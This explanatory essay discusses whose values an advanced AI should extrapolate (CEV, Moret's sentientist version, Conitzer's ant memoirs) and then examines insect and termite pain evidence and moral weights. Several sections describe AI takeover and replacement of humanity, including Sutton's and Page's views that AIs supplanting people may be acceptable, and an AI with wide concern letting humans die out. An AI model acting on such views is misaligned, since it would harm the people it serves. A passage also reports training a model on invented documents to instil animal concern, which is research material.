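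Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard for the same problem. The people who contributed to the project would get a single yes-or-no vote, cast according to their idealised wishes, on the plan that came from everyone's wishes. If they voted no, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person's idealised wishes that would disregard others if it had unlimited power. If they rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. The effect of this filter depends heavily on who counts as "others". If only humans count, people who would let animals suffer keep their full say, but if every creature that can feel counts, the filter might exclude most of the people it was supposed to represent.

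### Moret's proposal to include every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that an advanced AI's goal should be extrapolated from the wishes of all sentient beings. He calls this Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. It would include animals and any future computer programs that could feel. A being would qualify if there was a non-negligible chance that it was sentient, so termites might qualify before anyone had shown that they feel.

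Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that worked out only the wishes of its company's chief executive, or only those of men. On reflection, men might turn out to care about women as much as about themselves, but few people would want to rely on that. Moret thinks animals are in a worse position than women would be in this example, because humans already treat animals far worse than they treat one another. He asks readers to suppose that men had kept women in conditions like those of factory farms. Anyone who knew this would trust an AI built only on men's wishes even less.

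Moret's other argument is about the scale of possible suffering. Humans with a superintelligence might carry wild animals to other planets because they like nature, or simulate nature in detail for research. They might also create huge numbers of programs without noticing or caring that the programs could suffer. Copying them would take few resources, and neither they nor wild animals could easily tell anyone how they felt. Moret thinks even a small chance of suffering on this scale is a strong reason to include the possible victims in the base.

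New beings would join the base when they came into existence. Moret does not want the AI to satisfy whichever beings it expects to exist after it acts, because it could then create enormous numbers of very easily pleased minds whose wishes would outweigh everyone else's.

Moret considers the worry that predators might have violent wishes even after idealisation. He answers that their victims' wishes would be included too, and that a wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest a sentient being can have. He also considers the charge that the proposal is undemocratic because most people would vote against it. He replies that a vote restricted to humans assumes that only humans should have a say, which is the point in dispute. Democratic theory often holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and he thinks that if leaving out powerless humans is unfair,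 leaving out powerless animals is unfair as well. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that CEV would in effect replace humans with improved versions of themselves. Moret answers that the AI would change only models of people's minds, not the people themselves.

The answer about predators shows why the proposal would probably prevent extreme suffering, but it gives less assurance about anything else that humans value. Suppose the AI gave one equal share to each sentient being in the house in Los Angeles, and termites turned out to be sentient. A family of four would have four of the 1,004 shares, or about 0.4 per cent. If idealised termites still wanted to eat the rafters, the family would depend on their generosity. The AI could give termites smaller shares, but somebody would have to decide how much termites count before the process began.

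Moret's comparison with men and women also overlooks the difference between a being's welfare and its values. Women need a say partly because men do not always know what is good for women, and partly because women have their own views about how everyone should live. The first reason also applies to animals, but the second probably does not. An AI could give direct weight to animals' pleasure and pain without asking what a termite would want if it were far more intelligent. This would answer much of Moret's worry, and also the worry on Arbital about god-emperor pigs. Yudkowsky would object that the programmers were again writing their own morality into the machine, but they already made a moral choice when they chose living humans as the base.

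Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build his version. An AI that valued sentient programs might create vast numbers of them and then misjudge whether they were suffering. A simple error might reverse its goal, so that it pursued what sentient beings most wanted to avoid. People who wanted the AI to start from human wishes alone might also react so strongly against the proposal that animals ended up worse off. Moret presents his arguments as strong, but accepts that other considerations could outweigh them.

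### Humans who serve ants

Moret grants that nobody knows what a squirrel's idealised wishes would look like. In the 2025 chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks the harder question of whether such wishes have any definite content. The chapter is mostly imaginary memoirs by humans whose whole purpose is to do what ants want. The ants stand for people, and the humans for a superintelligence.

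In the earliest memoir, loyal and hard-working humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they can do nothing when the colonies start to die. In the next, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on huge farms and release them beside the nests. The ants cannot object, because they have no idea what a farm is. In other memoirs, the humans know a fungus is killing the colonies, but they may only give the ants information, or may only do things an ant could recognise, and the ants die. Humans with more freedom protect the ants from everything, including meteorites, and fill other planets with laboratories to do so. They leave the anthills exactly as they are because the anthill is sacred.

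The last memoir describes something close to CEV. Its narrator is an engineer who builds spaceships that carry ants at nearly the speed of light, because a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably want this if they understood physics. The engineer knows that the council was divided. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that understood physics would be a very different creature. The council might give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but it would then rely on its own idea of what is good for ants rather than on what the ants want.

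This is a serious problem for including termites in Moret's way, but it is less clear that humans are in the same position. Unlike ants, people already have wishes about how others should interpret their wishes, and many would like a doctor or a trustee to act on what they themselves would think if they knew more. Conitzer allows that language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, might let people go on learning without limit, but he sees no reason to be confident of this. He observes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it.

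Conitzer suggests that moral realists may be more willing to trust a superintelligence, since it might discover what is right better than humans could. He adds that this is reassuring only if people want to do what is right even at their own expense. In a footnote he imagines that the right thing is to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. Singer's answer to Williams's aliens implies that people should accept this if it really were right, whereas Williams would have asked anyone who accepted it which side they were on.

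### Whether machines should replace humans

Some people in the AI industry have argued that humans should not insist on remaining in charge. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells a New York Times account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, and the best to win. Musk said that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital beings of the future.

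The supplement also quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on how machines learn from reward. He asked an audience whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He said that other forms of life came before humans, and that it is arrogant to think the human form should last forever. This conflates being replaced with being killed. A person can accept that humans will one day give way to something else, as parents give way to their children, and still object to the killing.

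Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Page misjudged which side they are on, because they care about the welfare of all minds, including minds that run on transistors and have nothing in common with human ones. They hope that humanity will build a superintelligence some day, and they would hate a future locked into the values of the twenty-first century. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to care about neither humans nor anyone else, and they think it might not even be conscious. Soares, writing for engineers who think that a complex future must be good, imagines an AI that burns all life for fuel and fills galaxies with endlessly complicated puppet shows that nobody watches.

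They compare the problem to the paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society loses its tolerance by giving power to the intolerant. People who want a universe full of different kinds of beings should not hand it to a machine that would eliminate those beings. This is a good answer to the charge of speciesism, because an impartial person could oppose such a machine for the sake of animals and aliens as well as humans. Its actions would be wrong under both Bentham's and Singer's principles.

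The answer depends on a prediction about what the machines would be like. The supplement says that most possible minds would not value other minds, but programmers train AI systems on human writing rather than picking a mind at random. This training might make the systems more likely to care about others, or only better at talking as if they did. If people knew that an AI would be conscious, happy and kind to other creatures, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to rely on their other objection to its replacing humanity, that killing everyone who stands in the way of a better future would be monstrous in itself.

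In a 2024 series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who described the household with the ants, raised a further difficulty. Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence with only slightly wrong values could ruin the future by pursuing them to an extreme. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks why this argument would not apply to other people. Two humans who reflected for a million years might also end up with slightly different values. If slight differences are so dangerous, each has reason to fear a future that the other controls.

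CEV was meant to avoid this by acting only where people agree, but Yudkowsky's worry about the 80 per cent who may not be nice shows that agreement could be hard to find. Carlsmith thinks that people with different values can live together, rather than treat one another as enemies, by being tolerant, respecting one another's boundaries and sharing power. He thinks these habits should also affect how humans approach AIs. A machine that wanted only puppet shows might do none of these things. But if it is dangerous because it would seize everything, and not just because its values are strange, then strange values alone are not a reason to keep a being from power, nor does having human values make someone safe.

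### Whether wider concern could endanger humans

Moret worries that an AI loyal to humans would neglect other beings. According to a 2026 argument, an AI with very wide concern might instead neglect humans. People who think that a human matters more than a dog usually cite the human's richer thoughts, relationships or plans. An AI that learned this reasoning from human writing might apply it to beings as far above humans as humans are above dogs, which it might create or meet in space. It could let people die out without hating them, just as engineers can flood a valley without hating the squirrels there.

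One way to prevent this is to hold that all beings above a certain level count equally, however clever they are. But the AI might then decide to fill the universe with as many beings as possible who barely reach that level, and find that ordinary humans take up too much room. The conclusion is that people who want humanity to survive should build AIs with a specific commitment to its survival, just as a nation defends its own people without asking whether the world would be better off if another nation replaced it.

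The danger in this argument comes more from ranking beings than from caring about many of them. Kagan's hierarchy is vulnerable because it gives more weight to beings with greater capacities, and it has no obvious reason to stop at humans. Singer's principle is less vulnerable because it would count a human toothache as much as an equal pain in a superior being, though the interests of a being that could suffer or enjoy a thousand times as much might still outweigh human interests in most conflicts. Regan's theory of rights would forbid the AI to kill people for the benefit of their successors, whatever the successors were like.

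Wider concern increases competition for resources, as the family's four shares out of 1,004 show. Some specific protection for humans might therefore be sensible, but it need not put humans first in everything. An AI could refuse to kill or displace people and still give full weight to animal suffering in all its other decisions, much as McMahan thinks a father may save his own child first but may not kill a stranger. But an AI committed only to human survival would have no reason to avoid the outcomes Moret fears.

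### Training language models to consider animals

Nobody can yet test what a superintelligence would do if its concern extended beyond humans, but researchers can change how much consideration existing systems show to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried this in *Alignment midtraining for animals* with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model (a program that learns to produce text from a large body of writing).

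The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 2,500 invented documents, such as reports from research institutions, which another AI system had written from templates. The documents described organisations that considered animal welfare and got better results. They also claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for other creatures, but they never told the model to care about animals. Appeals to trusted institutions worked especially well. A second copy of the model learned from a similar number of questions about animals, paired with compassionate answers. Neither method resembles Singer's way of persuading people, which is by argument. The documents worked more like an upbringing, by repeatedly linking compassion with success and with being a good AI.

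Brazilek and Tidmarsh then tested both copies on Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), a set of 26 questions about farming, wildlife, research, city planning and encounters with unfamiliar or fictional species. Another language model marked each answer as a pass or a fail on up to 13 points. These include whether the answer considers the animals' interests, offers cheap ways to reduce harm, gives more weight to harms that are more severe or affect more animals, and admits uncertainty. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores badly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both copies further on ordinary material unrelated to animals, as is usual for commercial models, and tested them again.

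| Further unrelated training | Score after learning from documents | Score after learning from questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it was almost gone after 5,000 examples, and the small remaining difference could easily be due to chance. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's list of contributions that the improvement survives later training. The copy trained on documents also received about 27 times as much text about compassion, so its early lead may have come from the amount of text rather than its form. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this, and also that they used only one small model and have not yet checked the automatic marker against human experts.

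A high score partly reflects agreement with the people who wrote the test. One of the 13 points is whether an answer avoids suggesting that some animals deserve less care because of their species or how people typically use them. An answer that followed Singer's view would do well on this point, but a model that reasoned carefully and reached a view like Elizabeth Anderson's, on which people owe more to dogs than to vermin, might lose marks.

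The researchers also tested whether training on the animal documents affected how the model treated people, by comparing it with a model trained on similar documents about urban density. On 15 questions, mostly about compassion for humans and the use of power, the model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for humans, although those documents never mentioned them. This difference persisted after further training, unlike the early lead on ANIMA. It is slight evidence against the fear that concern for animals reduces concern for people. But a small model's answers to 15 questions are weak evidence of what a far more powerful system would do if the interests of humans and other beings conflicted.

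ANIMA also includes control questions, which check that a model does not extend moral concern to things that only look like sentient beings. Both copies answered all of them correctly. The controls use things that everyone agrees cannot feel, so a model could pass them all and still be unable to answer questions about termites.

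## Evidence on whether termites feel, and what follows if they might (2019 to 2026)

Termites can't tell us whether the gas hurts, so researchers look for signs that make pain more or less likely. People already do this with dogs. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, imagine an injured dog that winces, limps, licks its wound, avoids the place where it got hurt and seeks out painkilling drugs. None of these signs proves that the dog is in pain, but together they make it very likely.

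### Eight signs of pain

In 2020 the British government asked Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology at the London School of Economics, to lead a study of which animals it should regard as sentient. According to *Six-legged suffering* in The Biologist, his team drew up eight criteria, and their work led Parliament to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in 2022. The new law left out insects, so Birch and several biologists applied the same criteria to them. *Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) graded six orders of insects (large groups such as the beetles). Termites and cockroaches belong to the order Blattodea, whose adults met six of the eight criteria. Flies and mosquitoes also met six, and no other order met as many.

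| Criterion | What researchers look for | Met by adult Blattodea? |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Nerve cells that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals | Yes |
| Integrating brain regions | Parts of the brain that combine information from several senses | Yes |
| Integrated nociception | Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Yes |
| Effect of painkillers | Drugs, or the body's own chemicals, change how the animal reacts to harm | Yes |
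| Trade-offs | The animal weighs harm against reward and chooses flexibly | Not shown |
| Self-protection | The animal tends or guards the injured part of its body | Yes |
| Learning | The animal learns to avoid harm in ways that go beyond the simplest conditioning | Yes |
| Wanting painkillers | An injured animal seeks out a painkiller | Not shown |

Behaviour matters because an animal could have all the right nerves and still react only by reflex. Bumblebees will put up with unpleasant heat to feed on sugar water, and they make similar choices from memory when neither the heat nor the sugar is there. Crump and colleagues take this to mean that the bees compare good and bad on a common scale, as pleasure and pain plausibly allow humans to do. The Chittka Lab describes a similar result in flies, which are less likely to jump away from extreme heat when they are hungry. Headless flies can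 still jump, but hunger makes no difference to them, so the brain must be involved in the choice.

No experiment has yet shown that insects want painkillers. In one experiment, injured honeybees drank no more morphine than uninjured ones, but insects lack the receptors that morphine acts on, so the result is weak evidence either way.

In this framework, meeting five or more criteria counts as "strong evidence". Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that this means evidence strong enough to justify some precautions. It does not mean that the animals definitely feel pain, or even that they probably do.

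### How much of the result comes from cockroaches

Fischer and colleagues also warn that an order's score often comes from only one or a few species. In the 2023 article, five of the six people who wrote the insect review say the evidence is strongest for adult "flies and cockroaches", which include well-studied laboratory species, and do not mention termites. Rowe's example of self-protection in the termites' order, in *Research Summary*, is also about cockroaches, which may groom a puncture wound on the abdomen.

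The findings about anatomy apply best to termites. All adult insects have brain regions that combine information from different senses, and every insect species studied so far has at least some of the genes for detecting damage. Biologists have found pathways linking damage detection to these brain regions in distantly related insects, so termites probably have them as well. Termites would then meet perhaps three of the framework's criteria, which it calls "substantial" rather than strong evidence. Whether they meet more depends on how similar they are to cockroaches.

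Termites evolved from within the cockroach family tree, so a trait that their cockroach ancestors had is likely to persist unless something removed it. But termites have changed a great deal. The German cockroach eats almost anything and has a record number of genes for taste and smell, while termites, which live mainly on wood, have far fewer. Termites might also have lost wound-tending, since natural selection preserves it less strongly in an animal whose nestmates eat the injured.

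*Do Termites Avoid Carcasses?* reports that workers of the Formosan subterranean termite groomed mutilated nestmates significantly more than healthy or dead ones. Grooming made up about a fifth of what they did when they met a mutilated termite, probably because they were checking how bad the damage was before rejecting the worst cases. The workers could evidently detect the damage, but this does not show whether the mutilated termite felt it. To test for self-protection, researchers would have to observe whether injured termites tend their own wounds.

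### Recent experiments on ants and crickets

Biologists might expect insects that sacrifice themselves for a colony to show fewer signs of pain than other insects. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, tested this on black garden ants. They injured some ants by cutting off or burning one foot, then put injured and uninjured ants on a hot plate and slowly raised the temperature. Uninjured ants liked 32°C but avoided 38°C. Four days after the injury, ants with a missing foot began to speed up at 36°C, while ants that had only been anaesthetised and handled did so at 38°C. Doctors call a painful response to something normally painless *allodynia*, and in people it can last long after an injury.

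The burned ants responded less consistently. They sped up only at 40°C, later than the uninjured ants, but the share of time they spent moving changed sooner. About 43 per cent of burned ants limped shortly after the injury, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

A reaction that lasts for days is harder, but not impossible, to explain as a reflex. Fruit flies that have lost a leg stay oversensitive to heat for three weeks, and a fly without its head cannot complete its escape from heat. But the injury causes the oversensitivity by killing nerve cells in the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, so the experiment does not show that the fly's brain produces an unpleasant feeling. The ant results are good evidence against the general idea that colony life removes such reactions. They are weaker evidence about termites, because ants are related to bees and wasps, and termites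 became social separately.

A 2026 experiment tested 80 house crickets for self-protective behavior. Researchers touched one antenna of each cricket with a probe at 65°C, touched it with the same probe unheated, or left the cricket alone, according to Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*. Observers then watched ten minutes of film without knowing which treatment each cricket had received. After the hot probe, crickets were more than twice as likely to groom that antenna and spent about four times as long doing so. According to ScienceAlert, crickets now meet five criteria. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* makes the same claim for the order that includes bees and ants, which met four in 2022.

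These rising scores partly reflect how much work researchers have done. An order gains a point when someone finds a sign of pain, but loses none when someone finds good evidence that the sign is absent. Fischer and colleagues propose counting such negative evidence against an order, and giving more weight to better evidence and to more informative criteria.

### The sceptics' case

Shelley Adamo, a Canadian researcher who studies insect behaviour, thinks insects could do all this without feeling anything. In *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019), she points out that all organisms, even bacteria, can detect damage in some way. People with a completely severed spinal cord still flex an ankle when the foot gets an electric shock, but they feel no pain there.

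Adamo argues that insects can do with simple circuits what mammals do with elaborate ones. Dogs that have received shocks they could not avoid are later slow to learn to escape avoidable ones, and psychologists have used this as a model of depression. A cockroach's leg, attached to a single cluster of about 1,000 nerve cells, can show a similar change. Adamo writes that either the cluster can be depressed or the behaviour needs no psychological experience.

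Some insect behavior also looks nothing like a response to pain. Adults of several species walk on damaged legs, and some insects go on feeding while another animal eats them. Adamo has seen injured cockroaches eat their own internal organs.

Her main argument is that insects seem to have something like the early stages of human pain without the brain network that makes it hurt. Doctors have recorded activity from electrodes inside patients' brains while giving them painful stimuli such as laser pulses. The signals first travel along two parallel routes, one for sensation and the other for emotion. The patient feels pain only a fraction of a second later, when a wider network combines these signals with others, such as memory. Insects also process damage in two centres, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, but researchers have found no direct connection between them, and both have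 few outgoing nerve cells. A honeybee's mushroom bodies can contain 170,000 nerve cells of their own but send their output through only a few hundred.

Nerve cells also take a lot of resources to build and run, so even a modest experience of pain would have to bring some benefit. Adamo doubts that it would, because work in artificial intelligence suggests that simple circuits that need few resources can produce useful behaviour without experience. She concludes that insects are unlikely to feel pain. In a summary for general readers, Adamo (2019) adds that any pain they do feel probably lacks distress, sadness and other states that combine emotion with memory and thought.

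Another objection is to counting criteria at all. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that things nobody considers conscious can meet many of them. Unconscious people have nociceptors and respond to painkillers, and rats with the upper part of the brain removed still protect injured parts of their bodies. So each criterion is at best a modest reason to believe that an animal feels pain. Suppose someone gives termites a 10 per cent chance of feeling pain, then learns that they have a trait twice as common in animals that feel pain as in animals that do not. The chance rises to about 18 per cent. Three such traits would raise it to 47 per cent, but only if they were independent. An animal with pathways from its nociceptors to an integrating brain region must have both the nociceptors and the region, so treating these three criteria as separate reasons counts some of the evidence twice.

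### Replies to the sceptics

Many of the stories about insects ignoring injuries come from a 1984 paper by Craig Eisemann and colleagues, still the usual source for the claim that insects feel no pain. Rowe summarises a reply by the entomologist Meghan Barrett and the philosopher Bob Fischer, who object that these stories are anecdotes and may be unusual cases. In one study, only 0.63 per cent of badly injured black soldier fly larvae tried to eat their own wounds. Injured vertebrates sometimes behave normally too. Soldiers have kept fighting with terrible wounds, and prey animals hide a limp from predators. *Inhibition of pain or response to injury in invertebrates and vertebrates* (Gibbons and Sarlak, 2020) gives the example of a male mantis that goes on mating while the female eats him, which may mean only that something is suppressing his pain or his response to it.

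Barrett and Fischer also reply that different brain structures can produce the same ability. Scientists once thought that only animals with a neocortex could feel pain, but most now accept that birds feel it with a different structure. And some insect brains are not so small. One large wasp's brain has about 1.8 million nerve cells, the same number as a small gecko's.

Adamo's argument rests on how parts of the brain are connected, so pointing to brain size does not rebut it. But she admits that both of the centres she discusses have strong links to another region, the superior protocerebrum, which scientists understood poorly when she wrote. In 2024 an international team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells, which lets researchers search much more thoroughly for the network she says is missing. Finding it would weaken her argument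 but would not prove that flies feel pain. Barrett and Fischer claim only that the question is open.

Much of the work on the other side comes from a small group. Barrett is an author of the 2022 review, the 2023 article, the 2025 defence of the framework, the reply to Eisemann and the ant study. She and Fischer disclose that they are on the board of a society for insect welfare research. The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them, but this is no reason to dismiss their results.

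Wider support came in April 2024 with the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. Birch, Jeff Sebo and the philosopher Kristin Andrews organised it, and hundreds of scientists and philosophers have signed it. The declaration says there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a "realistic possibility" of consciousness in insects. It also says that ignoring such a possibility in decisions that affect an animal is irresponsible. It does not discuss termites in particular. The signatures are not experimental evidence, but they show that taking insect feelings seriously is no longer eccentric.

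### The termite or the colony

A termite colony responds to disease much as a body does. Davis, Meconcelli and colleagues (2018), in *Termites shape their collective behavioural response based on stage of infection*, exposed eastern subterranean termites to a deadly fungus and put them back among healthy nestmates. The nestmates groomed the exposed termites, much more so once the fungus had germinated, and ate them at a later stage. In *Defensive behavior is linked to altered surface chemistry following infection*, termites also ate living nestmates that researchers had injected with dead spores, but left alone those injected with a harmless salt solution. *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* explains that eating the sick feeds the colony and removes a source of infection. Human immune cells destroy infected cells for a similar reason.

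If single termites are like cells, perhaps only the colony could feel anything. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people who think consciousness is purely physical cannot easily rule out consciousness in groups. But the comparison with an immune system counts against the idea of a feeling colony as much as for it, because an immune system recognises threats, remembers them and responds flexibly, and hardly anyone thinks it feels.

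To look for evidence of feeling in single termites, researchers could repeat experiments already done on ants and crickets. They could isolate an injured termite from its nest and see whether it tended its own wound, stayed sensitive to heat for days or gave up food to avoid harm. Evidence of feeling in the colony would have to come from abilities that no single termite has. If a colony lost many workers at a feeding site and still avoided it after all the termites that had been there were dead and all scent marks had gone, the memory would in some way belong to the colony. Researchers would still have to show that the colony weighed this memory against other needs in one unified process, and even that might happen without feeling.

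If a colony can feel but its individual termites can't, killing a few hundred workers would injure one feeling being rather than kill hundreds. The evidence so far favours the single termite as the one that might feel, because it has nociceptors and a brain that brings signals together in one place, and nobody has found anything equivalent in a colony.

### Acting without knowing

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch thinks people should take precautions before they are certain an animal is sentient. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient, and if that evidence is good enough to help people design precautions. He counts insects as candidates, and he does not ask anyone to estimate the probability that a termite feels. In his view, precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and panels of ordinary citizens should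 decide what is proportionate.

Sebo, who reviewed Kagan's book, sets a lower bar, arguing that people owe at least some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. In 2023 he and the philosopher Robert Long assumed, for the sake of argument, that one chance in a thousand is enough. Such a threshold determines whether to consider the termites but not how much to do for them. It also means treating two beings very differently when their chances of sentience fall just above and just below it.

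Calculating *expected value* avoids the sudden jump. This means multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is, so a 1 per cent chance that a thousand termites suffer counts as much as the certainty that ten do. People can compare options this way only if they can supply the numbers. Birch's approach requires less precision and more judgement.

Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold of five criteria by comparing insects with birds. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, except those used in farming and research. On the evidence published by 1969, birds would have met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence. They argue that if Congress was right to give birds legal protection, people should at least give moral consideration to insects that meet six. Someone could object that birds were already much more likely to be sentient because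 they are more closely related to humans. Fischer and colleagues answer that regarding birds as mere automata was much more reasonable then than it is now. That may be true for psychologists, but people who kept parrots had good everyday reasons to disagree, and nobody has similar experience with termites.

Sceptics and believers disagree less about what to do than about whether insects feel. Eisemann and colleagues recommended caution with insects in 1984, and Fischer and colleagues report that Adamo takes precautions in her own laboratory. The father could think that termites probably feel nothing and still choose a quicker method if it was not much harder or more expensive. In November 2026, 126 academics and professionals asked British ministers for a clear process for deciding when new evidence should lead the law to recognise more animals. Veit (2026) points out in *Breaking News* that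 there is no established process for deciding when evidence about insects should prompt a review of whether to recognise them.

### How Rethink Priorities estimated weights

Calculating expected value requires a way to compare an insect's suffering with a person's. Bob Fischer led a project on this at Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation. He recalls in Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* that he had argued against insect pain more often than for it. The results surprised him because insects turned out not to differ much from many other animals in how likely they were to feel pain or how intense it might be.

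The project assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain and that equal amounts count equally, whoever feels them, which gives a termite a moral weight of one. Rethink Priorities estimated each animal's *welfare range*, the distance between the best and the worst it can feel, compared with the same distance in a human. If a bee's range is a tenth of a human's, a bee at its worst suffers a tenth as much as a person at their worst.

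Nobody can measure such a range directly, so the team listed about 90 traits that might indicate a wider one, such as anxiety-like behaviour and complex learning, and searched the scientific literature for each trait in 11 farmed species. The team used several models to turn the results into ranges. Some mainly counted traits, while another used the number of nerve cells. The team then ran simulations to combine the models and reduced the results to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. It published these figures in 2023, with humans set at 1.

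| Animal | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Middle estimate | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Honeybee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

Termites were not among the 11 species. A defender of the method would probably expect a termite's figure to fall among those for the other insects, but the low estimates of zero show that the team was far from sure about any of them.

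### The fumigation as a sum

The harm the gas does to the termites, in human equivalents, is the number of termites multiplied by the chance that they are sentient and by their moral weight. That weight must include both how much a termite can feel and how much a feeling of that size counts. One human equivalent is one person suffering for as long as the termites do, and as badly by human standards as the termites suffer by theirs.

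If 500,000 termites have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and each has a weight of 0.001 relative to a human, together they count as 500,000 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 50 human equivalents. With a 1 per cent chance and a weight of 0.00001, they count as 0.05. The first result is a thousand times the second, though both pairs of assumptions are guesses and neither is obviously unreasonable.

A colony of half a million would be subterranean termites, which nest in soil that fumigating the house would not reach. For the family's drywood colony of about 1,000 termites, the results are 0.1 and 0.0001.

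These numbers are easier to judge when converted into time. Suppose the termites take three days to die and suffer as badly as a termite can. At 0.1 human equivalents, their suffering is as bad as about seven hours of the worst pain a person can feel. At 0.0001, it is as bad as 26 seconds of that pain. Heating the house to kill the termites costs about twice as much as fumigating it with gas, and presumably kills them in hours rather than days. Many people would pay the difference to spare a stranger seven hours of agony, but they might hesitate to pay it to spare someone 26 seconds.

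The Rethink Priorities figures give much larger results. They already include the chance of sentience, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. The thousand termites come to 2 human equivalents at the middle estimate for silkworms and 13 at the estimate for black soldier flies. Over three days, 13 human equivalents would be as bad as 39 days of the worst human pain.

All these calculations exaggerate the harm of the gas in one respect, because they compare it with no suffering. Termites that escape the gas will die in some other way, and if they fall ill, their nestmates may eat them alive. The family should compare the gas with what would happen to the termites otherwise, and nobody knows whether that would be better.

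### Whether small weights can swamp human interests

Even tiny weights can add up to a large total when there are enough insects. If each of the 78,834 buildings that contractors fumigated in California in 2023 had one colony of 1,000 termites, the state total would be about 8 human equivalents under the more cautious assumptions and nearly 7,900 under the less cautious ones. For all insects, a common estimate is that ten quintillion (a one followed by 19 zeros) are alive at any time. If each has a 1 per cent chance of sentience and a weight of 0.00001, together they come to a trillion human equivalents, more than a hundred times the human population, so what happens to people would hardly affect the total.

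Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion", after a puzzle of Parfit's about huge populations whose lives are barely worth living. He doesn't think it gives people a reason to neglect one another, because they know much more about helping humans than about helping insects, and they can't help anyone for long if they neglect themselves. This makes the conclusion less alarming in practice, but humans would have priority only until people learned how to help insects on a large scale.

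Others would change the arithmetic. They could ignore very small chances altogether, but that again raises the question of where to set a threshold. Ryder's refusal to add up suffering across individuals would also avoid the problem, but he would have to say that one agony is worse than a million slightly milder ones. The family can avoid most of this trouble, because its choice between gas and heat affects only a thousand termites or so and doesn't require a view about every insect on earth.

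### Whether the weights mean anything

The weights depend heavily on what the person choosing them thinks is relevant. A fruit fly has 140,000 nerve cells and a human brain has about 86 billion, so counting nerve cells alone would give the fly a weight of about 0.0000016, thousands of times lower than the Rethink Priorities estimate for black soldier flies. Barrett and Fischer object to relying on nerve cells because elephants have about three times as many as humans and nobody thinks elephants are much more likely to feel pain. Counting traits is also open to objection, because it is unclear why an animal that learns in more complicated ways should be able to feel worse pain.

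Two people who agree on the possible weights can still get different averages. Suppose a termite's weight relative to a human's is either 1 or 0.001, and each is equally likely. Someone who measures everything in human pains gets an average weight of about 0.5. Someone who measures everything in termite pains finds that a human is worth either 1 termite or 1,000, which is 500.5 on average, so a termite is worth about 0.002 of a human. The first answer is about 250 times the second, although both use the same evidence. A possible solution is to keep human pain as the fixed unit, because people know what it feels like. Someone who doubts that human and termite pain can be measured in a common unit would reject both answers.

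The sum still has some use. If the termites' suffering has any weight above zero, a quicker method that costs the same is better, provided that it doesn't hurt them more. Anyone who wants to show that their suffering is negligible would have to say which of the numbers is too high.

### Why a weight is not a right to life

If the gas caused suffering that added up to fifty human equivalents, it would be as bad as fifty people being in comparable pain for the same time, but less bad than killing them. The sum leaves out what the termites lose by dying, though Singer and Bentham would think they lose little or nothing.

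Under Regan's theory, we cannot treat rights as amounts to add up. A person with little capacity for pleasure or pain would have a low welfare range, but killing that person for other people's benefit would be no more permissible than killing anyone else for it. A high total across many termites would not give each termite a right either. A termite could be in pain without being what Regan called a subject-of-a-life, and a thousand beings that each lack a right to life also lack one as a group.
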